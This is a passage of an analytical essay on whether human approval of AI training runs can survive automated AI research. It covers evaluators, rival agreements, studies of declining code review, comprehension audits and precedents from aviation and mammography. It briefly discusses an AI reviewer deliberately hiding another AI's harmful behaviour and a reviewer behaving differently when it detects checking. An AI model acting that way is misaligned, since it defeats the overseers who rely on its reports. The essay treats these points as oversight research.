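An assessor of this kind can find out things that no published framework reveals, such as whether the head of research had the evidence before she signed, how long she spent on it and whether her refusals hold. A frontier developer makes few enough large training runs that an assessor could review every approval. The assessor could also have confirmed the dates of Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it starts.

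The evaluators' main way to penalize a company is to publish what they find. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026) describes an arrangement that lets them do so independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. As an evaluator, METR has already reported that AI's help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Amodei makes much the same point, so this case doesn't yet show what happens when evaluators find something a company wants to hide.

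Access may also be a problem. According to thezvi, the developers who promised embedded evaluators are doing good things but are not showing them everything an employee would see, because companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. A company that wanted to evade an assessor could hold the important discussions elsewhere or end a voluntary arrangement. Both would be harder if the law required access, as Amodei wants, and harder still if the company could not choose its assessor.

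### Agreements between rivals

Developers that all prefer to keep their approvals could promise one another to keep them. The second of Amodei's three steps to pace AI development is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. He argues that companies should start before legislators do because laws take time, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing.

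Competition law makes mutual commitments harder. If rival companies agree to release new products more slowly, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel. Amodei therefore wants governments to help arrange talks between companies and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. An agreement on how to approve training runs should be easier to defend than an agreement on how often to start them, because the first leaves companies free to compete on results.

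Without a government behind it, the only penalty for breaking the agreement is that the others stop keeping it. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly they find out. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier game between two developers are monthly. A developer that secretly drops its approvals gains 1 a month for the m months until its rival notices, and then loses 1 a month for as long as the race continues. If δ is the probability that the race is still going on a month later, cheating doesn't pay as long as

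δᵐ ≥ ½

With a 10% chance each month that the race ends, δ is 0.9, and the agreement holds if rivals notice cheating within six months. With a 20% chance, they have three months to notice. If faster AI raises the payoff for cheating from 4 to 6, the left side has to reach ¾, and at a δ of 0.9 rivals have only two months. Agreements are therefore most fragile when developers believe the race is nearly over. Embedded evaluators can help by reducing m if they are allowed to tell the other companies what they find.

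Companies can also make promises that depend on what others do. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer should work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster, unless doing so would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception makes the promise easier to give, but it lets the least cautious developer near the frontier set the pace for everyone. If each developer may judge for itself whether a rival is "demonstrably" less cautious, all of them can invoke the exception at once.

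Anthropic set a stricter condition for a full pause in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches calls this a pledge the company will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. The criticism is fair for pauses, which are a heavy burden. Anthropic's later 14-day wait has no such condition, which suggests that developers will accept small delays even if their rivals don't. A two-day approval is a smaller delay still, at least while the rest of a project takes months.

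Amodei trusts imitation more than treaties. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a new hire, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. So a developer that drops an approval could lose some of the people it needs most. thezvi likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. And if AI does most of the research, researchers' threats to work elsewhere will matter less.

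### Checking a promise across companies and borders

The main objection to all these agreements is that nobody can verify them. Anthropic raises this objection itself, even though it hopes for a pause. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips and electricity it uses have many other purposes. A developer that continues in secret while the others stop may take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Arms control regimes have solved such problems, but they took decades to build the necessary equipment and trust.

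Approvals are in one way harder to verify than a pause. A large run uses a lot of power, so a satellite or a meter may detect it, but nothing outside the company shows whether a person thought about the run before it started. A treaty inspector could confirm that a data centre had been idle for 60 days without knowing whether anyone had read the safety evidence.

Some proposed technology would help with both. *Keep the Future Human* describes attested training, in which a training procedure produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing used. It also describes licences that must be renewed continually, so that a model stops working if renewal is withheld. A designer could extend the idea by building chips that cannot start a large run without the approver's digital signature. A developer could then not skip the approver without leaving a gap in the record, but it could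 still press her to sign without checking the run.

To work across borders, the inspectors need permission from governments that distrust each other. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It therefore asks for the tools before anyone decides how to use them. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter, as having in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

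AI Futures Project's *Plan A* centres on a joint regime with China for regulating AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) reports that the plan would pause frontier development for a couple of years and include some far-fetched ways of preventing cheating, and compares the plan's picture of world leaders to a fairy tale.

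The first responses to Amodei's September essay support the comparison. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), by the newsletter writer Alberto, recounts that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global AI governance. The US and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This could be a start, but it gives neither government the right to inspect anything.

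Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that action within the United States can't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as the remaining lead allowed. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might get there first.

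Both are arguing about delays of months or years, but approvals can cause far shorter ones. Suppose that an American developer requires three two-day approvals per project and is six months ahead of a Chinese developer that requires none but is otherwise equal. If each project includes 60 days of machine time and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the approvals lengthen it by only about 10%, and the Chinese developer needs about five years to catch up. During that time the United States could keep its approvals without an agreement with China, using only its own laws to hold American rivals to the same rule.

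If AI can speed up the machine time as well, the same lead is gone in less than two months. The developer could win back most of that time with quicker approvals. A single six-hour approval would make the lead last about four years, again assuming the rival is otherwise equal. A country that wants slower and more thorough approvals than these would need its rivals to accept them too, and a way to check that they had.

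## Whether human approvers still check what they approve

The disagreement over approvals is partly about whether the head of research knows what she is approving. People who expect approvals to cap the speed of research usually assume she reads the evidence. If she approves without reading it, she delays nothing, so a rival gains nothing by dropping the same step, and the approval can last indefinitely without protecting anyone.

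### What a meaningful approval needs

Clymer and colleagues proposed four safeguards for when AI speeds up or takes over much of a developer's research. Two are tools for catching unauthorised training runs and a duty to warn the home government. They also want developers to protect their most important software from theft by people or AI systems, since a thief could continue the research with no approver. Finally, they want developers to thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and how they establish that the systems are safe.

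*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. An approver therefore needs understanding, time, information and the power to refuse. Of the safeguards, only the demand for understanding concerns what she knows. It is strict, because developers must understand how their models came about as well as know the facts. But none of the safeguards gives her time to reach that understanding or ensures that her refusal is upheld.

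| What she needs | What it means for a large training run | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She can explain what the run changes and why the safeguards should work | She has to ask an AI system to answer for her |
| Time | She has hours to read the evidence and ask about it | Requests arrive faster than she can read them |
| Information | She sees failures and doubts, some of them from a source other than the AI under review | She sees only a summary that the AI wrote |
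| Power to refuse | The run stays stopped until the team meets her objection | Managers overrule her or find someone else to sign |

An approver stops a dangerous run only if the evidence contains the warning sign, she reads that part of it, she recognises what it means, and her refusal holds. If the chances of these are 80%, 50%, 70% and 90%, she stops about a quarter of the dangerous runs. If the company then cuts her reading time so that she reads a tenth of the evidence instead of half, she stops about 5% of them.

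Official figures on automation don't show which case applies. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that "leads" is defined so that a person supervises the AI and approves its output but doesn't have to understand it. The paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

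### Review in open-source AI projects

No frontier developer publishes figures on how well its staff understand what AI produces, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public code on GitHub. Their data covered 2,135 repositories, or project archives, belonging to 224 organisations. They included every public repository from 179 AI developers, but only those about AI from 45 larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft. Developers merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes each quarter. Bodkin and colleagues compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, when agentic coding tools had left no detectable trace.

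The study counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author gave it a formal review within eight weeks. It treated 42 accounts separately because each had merged 300 or more changes in at least one quarter, and split the remaining changes by whether they showed traces of AI use. The table's figures per reviewed change come from dividing the study's monthly totals.

| Changes | Reviewed by a person | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change | Comments per 1,000 lines |
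|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, ordinary accounts | 77% | 370 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| June 2026, no AI use detected | 79% | 600 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| June 2026, AI use detected | 71% | 770 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| June 2026, highest-volume accounts | 20% | 730 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

People still review about 80% of changes without detected AI use, much as they did before. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate for changes with no detected AI use and 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

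Most of the fall comes from the size of the changes. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while the average change grew by two-thirds or more. If the extra lines are new logic, reviewers are examining much less of what matters. But the study also counts generated files and copied libraries as code, and if those are the extra lines, reviewers may be skipping what they always skipped. The number of comments also doesn't show how carefully reviewers read. A reviewer can study a good change for an hour and have nothing to add, and the study leaves out comments written in a general summary instead of beside a line.

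The comparison between AI and other changes is weaker still. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of changes by the end of the period, but some tools leave no trace, and a common way of merging code erases the traces that others leave. The other changes therefore almost certainly include a lot of AI-written code. Even regular contributors who never showed signs of using AI were submitting 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024.

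The gap in review rates between the two groups, typically about eight percentage points, also disappears under a different weighting. It appears when every change counts equally, which gives the busiest repositories the most weight. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each repository by its number of core contributors, the review rate in June 2026 was 78% for both groups. A few busy projects may be accepting AI code without review, but the data don't show that projects generally do so. The fall in comments is more robust, since it also appears in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

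The low review rate for the highest-volume accounts also needs careful interpretation. It fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% in 2026, while these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. Part of the drop comes from projects that joined the sample later, since the typical rate was still about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues also selected these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether AI wrote their changes or whether the changes were routine updates.

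The study covers only code review in public projects. Staff doing private research at a frontier developer have more to lose from a bad change and less time to look for one. The study shows that the share of changes marked as reviewed by a human can stay the same while comments on the code become fewer, as one would expect if approval were becoming nominal.

### A company that doubled its output

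Public data can't easily show what happens inside one organisation when its reviewers' load grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 proposed changes and the logs of the company's AI tools. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double their merged changes per head within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools.

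The number of changes per active developer did double, in the tenth month. To separate AI's effect from other causes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its old level, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

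The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

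Because the total grew so much, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have approved the additional work with just a click. That fits the view that people can't scale their checking. According to He and colleagues, the company kept pace despite this limit by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster. Late in the period, it began to approve some changes automatically.

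Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers were also no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written ones drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

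All this is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers undo a change only when somebody notices that it is bad, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Users soon complain about a serious fault in a business application, but a fault in the code that tests whether a model is dangerous may go unnoticed because it produces a reassuring result. The review figures also come from one company without a comparison group, so other changes there may have contributed to them.

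### Eight times the code

The company in that study had to handle about three times as many changes, but the typical Anthropic engineer's output of merged code rose eightfold. With an eightfold increase, a reviewer who used to receive 800 lines a day would receive 6,400. At 400 lines an hour, her daily reading would grow from two hours to 16.

| What the company does | Reading hours a day | Share of the code read |
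|---|---|---|
| She keeps to two hours | 2 | 12.5% |
| She does nothing but review | 8 | 50% |
| It hires seven more reviewers, at two hours each | 16 | 100% |
| She covers everything in two hours | 2 | 100%, at almost a line a second |

Only the third arrangement preserves the old standard. The records would look just as good under the last arrangement, since she would have approved every change.

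The number of missed faults grows by more than the share of unread code suggests, because more code also contains more faults. Suppose 800 lines contain one fault on average and she spots 70% of the faults in whatever she reads. Originally, 0.3 faults a day got past her. With eight times the code and two hours to read it, 7.3 get past her, about 24 times as many. An AI tool could help by choosing what she reads. If the eighth it picks contains 60% of the faults, she misses 4.6 a day, which is still 15 times the original number. Even with that help, getting back to 0.3 would require AI to write code with about 94% fewer faults than people did. That is possible, but somebody would have to check that AI had achieved it.

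Hiring runs into a problem that Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, sets out for patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The load on reviewers is the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If this load grows by a fraction g every year, multiplying the number of reviewers by κ postpones the day they are overwhelmed by

ln κ / ln(1 + g) years

If the review load grows 30% a year, doubling the staff offsets 2.6 years of growth. If it rises eightfold in about two years, it nearly triples each year, and doubling the staff offsets only eight months of growth. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, and that the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

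Naito recommends limiting how much enters review, because slowing the growth of the load helps far more than a one-off increase in staff. Patent offices have to handle whatever the public sends them, but an AI developer can tell its agents to submit less. Its research would then move only as fast as people read, which is the limit it was trying to avoid.

### What people add, and what they stop learning

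An approver needs time to read the work, but she also has to be able to judge it. An experiment by the Yale economist Merali (2025) gives some reason to doubt that people can judge work that is better than their own. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results on a scale up to 7.

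On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI received an average grade of 3.5, and people with AI about 4.3. When the models did the same tasks alone, their grades rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, to above 6 for the best model. But people using the best models still scored about 4.3. People improved the weak models' work but made the strong models' work worse.

The trial did not test human review, so we can't conclude from it that review spoils good AI work. Participants used a chatbot while doing a task of about 26 minutes, and nobody gave them a finished piece of AI work to accept or reject. Some may never have asked the model for a complete answer. Still, a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so anyone who recognised an excellent answer on the screen had a good reason to hand it in. Merali suggests that people can improve only on output slightly better than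 their own.

If that carries over to AI research, keeping people involved could make the work worse as well as slower. A head of research who can only approve or reject a training plan can't ruin it by rewriting it, but she can still reject a good plan or approve a bad one. To avoid both, she needs the judgement that participants seemed to lack. The participants were not experts in AI safety, and a plan for a training run takes far longer to study than their tasks did, so the trial is more a reason to worry about approvals than a measure of how well they work.

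Using AI may also weaken the understanding an approver starts with. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and let a randomly chosen group use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower (0.74 standard deviations) on a later test without it, and didn't finish the task significantly faster. Participants who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

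Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that AI access lowered the scores, but not that delegation was the reason, because participants chose how to use the AI and those who delegated may have been less interested to begin with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. Among 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who benefited had mostly asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.

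Neither experiment involved experienced researchers or lasted long enough to show whether years of expertise fade. But the participants who delegated almost everything scored worst, and a head of research delegates about as much when her agents design the run, write the code and summarise the results. She might keep more of her understanding if an AI system explained the plan and she then answered questions about it unaided, much like the quiz Schulman proposed, though this would take longer than reading a summary.

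### Letting AI do the reviewing

The obvious answer to a shortage of human attention is to have AI systems review each other's work. The best argument for this is Anthropic's retrospective test, in which an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs people missed.

If human reviewers catch 70 of 100 bugs and the tool finds a third of the other 30, only 20 get through instead of 30, which is a good reason to add the tool. To replace the reviewers without letting more than 30 through, the tool would also have to catch 60 of the 70 bugs they catch, or 86%. Anthropic's test contained no bugs that human reviewers had caught, so it gives no reason to drop human review.

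An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. If both are copies of one model, the reviewer will often find the same mistakes reasonable. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff now have to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. Clymer and colleagues also worry that an AI reviewer might deliberately fail to report harmful behaviour by another AI system.

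Naito objects on principle that somebody must also verify a fallible verifier, and that a person who approves work based on its verdict certifies something nobody has reviewed. Taken strictly, this would rule out most human institutions, where managers routinely sign on the word of fallible subordinates. Managers can do this because they have some idea of how often their subordinates are wrong and can punish them for it. A developer could learn how often its AI reviewer is wrong by planting faults and having people check a sample of its verdicts. This may well be enough for ordinary bugs, but it works much less well if the reviewer can distinguish planted faults from real ones and behaves differently when it detects signs of checking.

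### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

Chan and colleagues propose that developers measure the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. In the code-review example, the research needs 16 hours of review a day and gets two. Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave far more detailed logs than people do, and nobody minds if a company monitors them constantly. Researchers who no longer write code could spend the time on review, but they could also spend it making models more capable, which would increase the need for review.

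The easier measures for a company to start with include how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what its permission lists let AI do without asking. Counting the times AI systems tried to get around controls takes somewhat more work. The hardest measure is a retrospective on past defects, which would record how serious each one was, how long it went unnoticed, and who or what had reviewed it. Chan and colleagues also suggest directing an AI system to sabotage experiments to see whether the usual oversight catches it.

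Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures arrive late and don't show when to stop. It isn't clear, for example, whether a rise from five days to nine in the average time to find a serious defect means there is too much automation. Sabotage tests may also show only whether the monitoring software works, not whether the people in charge understand anything. Bodkin and colleagues propose earlier signs, mostly taken from records of researchers' exchanges with their agents: how concrete the instructions are, how often people probe the agents' work, how long they look at the output, and whether they correct the documentation. They treat these signs as hints about where to look, since good figures don't prove that anyone understands. Staff could also easily fake these signs once they knew the signs counted, for example by leaving a page open for an hour.

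### Audits that stop work nobody can explain

Their main proposal is to question people directly. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and study it without telling the team. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice and question its members for up to about ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions. At least one person has to show a thorough understanding of each important part of the design, the code and the process. The team needs only good familiarity with the results, and nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the field generally knows.

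If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its right to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme at a frontier developer that requires people to show they understand the work for it to continue.

One invented case shows what an audit could find that ordinary measures would miss. A team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the system leaves out runs that stop early. When a colleague is asked to show where the code does this, he finds that it gives those runs a middling score on every test they never took, so an unfinished version could win. Nobody knows whether this has already happened.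 The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every change to the system and had taken the normal amount of time to do so.

Auditors can't examine everything, but they can detect a widespread loss of understanding from a small random sample. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Projects that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
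|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter are therefore enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The formula assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, they need 35 audits. After finding one failure, the developer knows that it has a general problem but still has to look for the other projects affected. A random sample can easily miss a single crucial project, so the auditors may choose some projects that look risky.

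The audits themselves would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting preparation. Work continues unless a team fails. The main burden would be the time researchers need to understand their agents' work well enough to pass. The audit asks about important choices and likely failures, so they wouldn't have to read all 6,400 lines, but they would have to do much more than click to approve. A developer that took the audits seriously would probably produce less, so it has the same competitive reason to weaken them as to weaken the approvals. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and consider outside mandates the strongest protection.

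Nobody has tried the audits at a frontier developer, and a pilot with few failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the auditors ask poor questions. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access have a reason to ask easy ones. Teams might cram, although short notice makes that harder. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to protect staff from punishment so that staff have less reason to cheat.

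Understanding doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In another invented case, an engineer reruns a test that gave a strange result, gets a normal one and reports only that. He can explain what he did and, when pressed, admits he can't justify it. He passes the audit, with advice to be more rigorous, because it tests whether people know what they have done. A safety review is still needed to judge whether the work was good enough.

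A developer does only a few large training runs a year, so it would not need to sample those approvals and could check them all. Auditors could question the head of research before she signs, which would add perhaps a day to the wait. If they questioned her afterwards, the run would start on time, but the company might not learn until the model existed that nobody had understood the run.

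## Whether approvals kept by rule have lasted in other fields

AI developers have required approvals of this kind for only a few years, too short a time to show whether such rules last. Airlines, breast screening, metros, stock markets and nuclear forces have longer records of keeping people in jobs that machines could do, or nearly do. People still do some of these jobs but no longer do others. One regulator has just brought back a second pilot after forty years.

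### Airline crews

In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better equipment gradually made the last three unnecessary, but in the United States flight engineers stayed in the cockpit after they were no longer needed. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in February 1968. Boeing had designed the aircraft for two pilots, but United had to fly it with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

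The pressure came from pilots' unions. *Aviation's Safeguard*, published by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), says the union's policy was part of the reason for the larger crew. According to *How Many Pilots?*, a short government history of the dispute, the union argued that three pilots were safer than two. It did not claim that two were unsafe in a cockpit designed for two. Its argument gave no standard for when a crew was large enough, and it eventually lost.

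The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that a deal with the union in early 1981 averted a walkout and led to an official inquiry. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) looked at the safety record, air traffic, cockpit technology, human factors and certification. It concluded that two people could safely fly the new DC-9-80. By then the third crew member's job had survived at United for 13 years. United paid an extra salary on every flight, but the job did not slow its 737s.

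The requirement for a second pilot has lasted better. European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. In 2017 Airbus and Dassault asked EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, to review whether one could be enough, and Airbus expected to have the technology ready in some aircraft by 2025. According to the magazine FLYER, an Airbus A350 has since taxied, taken off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls.

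EASA had researchers study whether one pilot could fly the cruise while the other rested, and whether one pilot could fly the whole flight alone. The researchers held workshops, surveyed pilots and ran simulator experiments. In 2025 EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, the evidence was not enough to show that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. This is not a finding that one pilot is more dangerous, but the second pilot stays because anyone proposing the change has to show that it is safe.

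Most of the problems EASA lists concern the pilot who would remain. She might fall ill, get drowsy, wake from a rest too groggy to act, or need the toilet, and nobody would be there to cross-check her. An aircraft with no pilots would avoid most of these problems, so in this respect cutting a crew from two to one is harder to justify than cutting it to none. An AI developer with a single head of research has a milder version of the same problem, because that person has to sleep.

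EASA now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpit" equipment that reduces workload and monitors whether pilots are alert. They will have to prove its benefits on normal flights with two pilots before anyone considers smaller crews. The pilots' union ALPA still warns, in its *RCO Update* (2025), that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended.

For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two, as long as training and checks met set conditions. In September 2026 it announced the end of these exemptions, restoring the requirement for a second pilot. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, puts the number of affected aircraft at roughly 1,250.

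The FAA had accepted extra training in place of a second pilot, but some of that training was not done properly. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that an FAA review begun in 2024 found incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions did not allow, and improper checks by examiners, some with falsified records. In one category, the FAA withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of 14 holders.

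The accident figures are weaker evidence. Over 18 years, these jets had accidents about twice as often as some other Citations, but both groups were flown by a single pilot, so the comparison doesn't show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented. The FAA also mentioned two fatal crashes in 2025, but investigators have not yet determined what caused either.

### The second reader of a mammogram

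Many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read every mammogram independently. An average reading takes 59 seconds, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study. At that speed, the second reading takes about 1,640 hours for every 100,000 women. That time matters mainly because radiologists are scarce.

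AI can already do much of the reading of mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for doing no worse than two radiologists.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, provides the strongest evidence on reducing the number of human readings. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to a procedure in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancers. Radiologists using AI had a 44% lower reading workload and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

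Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The study used this measure because finding more cancers doesn't prove that the procedure is better, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

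The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, so the procedure passed, though an increase of 18% is still consistent with the data. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and didn't produce more false alarms. Establishing this took more than 100,000 women and years of follow-up, even though at least one radiologist still looked at every scan.

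Another trial, of 31,301 women, went further by testing a procedure in which AI cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them. Every scan also went through standard double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone, according to the French Institut National du Cancer. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower under the AI procedure. The procedure found over 15% more cancers but also called back around 14% more women, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

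The British study offers some reassurance that people still check. In it, AI flagged 1,345 extra scans for senior readers to review. The readers dismissed over half of them after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, and called back only 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. These readers had time to look and used information that the AI had not considered. An approver who sees only an AI's summary of a training run has no such advantage.

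Guidelines have lagged behind the trials. In mid-2026 the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* still suggested using two readers supported by AI and advised against using a single reader supported by AI. They rated the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. Neither recommendation directly covers MASAI's procedure, in which some scans get one reader and others get two.

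New Italian guidelines do suggest that procedure, although they advise against replacing the second reader with AI. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that the recommendations are not binding and that a shortage of radiologists is one of the main reasons for them. Many Italian regions can't yet offer screening to all women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74. The practice of using a second reader is therefore weakening even without competition between hospitals, because requiring one for every scan can leave some women unscreened.

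### Drivers on metro trains

Metros show that people can keep a job long after a machine is able to do it. The *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, totalling 1,026 km. It forecast that this length would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects went to plan. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives 1,686 km for 2023, an increase of 64%. The two counts may not cover exactly the same lines, but growth clearly fell far short of the forecast. Automated metros still made up only 9% of the world's metro length, about four decades after such trains began running.

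Unions or rules may have protected some of the staff, as Schulman believed they had on the New York subway, but much of the delay has a physical cause. Converting an old line means replacing the signalling, replacing or heavily modifying the trains, and protecting the track at every platform, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. An operator can recover the cost within a decade if it converts the line when the old equipment wears out. New lines need no conversion, and UITP expects full automation to become their usual design.

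Metros are thus a poor test of how long a rule can last, but they show that other obstacles, such as having to replace trains, can keep a person in the job. AI research has little of this protection, because a developer can drop an approval without replacing comparable equipment.

### Orders on a stock exchange

Stockbrokers once handled customers' orders one at a time. By 2010 many let customers send orders electronically to an exchange under the broker's identity. That year the SEC, the US securities regulator, proposed new rules in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, partly because trading had become faster and more automated. The rule it adopted required brokers to run automated checks before an order reaches the market, rather than have a person approve each order, as JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule Concerning Risk Management* describes.

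These checks stop orders that exceed preset limits on credit or capital, or that look like mistakes. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of them, with few exceptions, so it can't leave them to the customer whose orders they check. A person who spent three seconds on each order would need more than 800 hours to check a million, and prices would have moved long before she decided.

People still set the limits and decide some exceptions. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, recommends training traders in how to request credit limit changes and when to release orders stopped by a "soft block".

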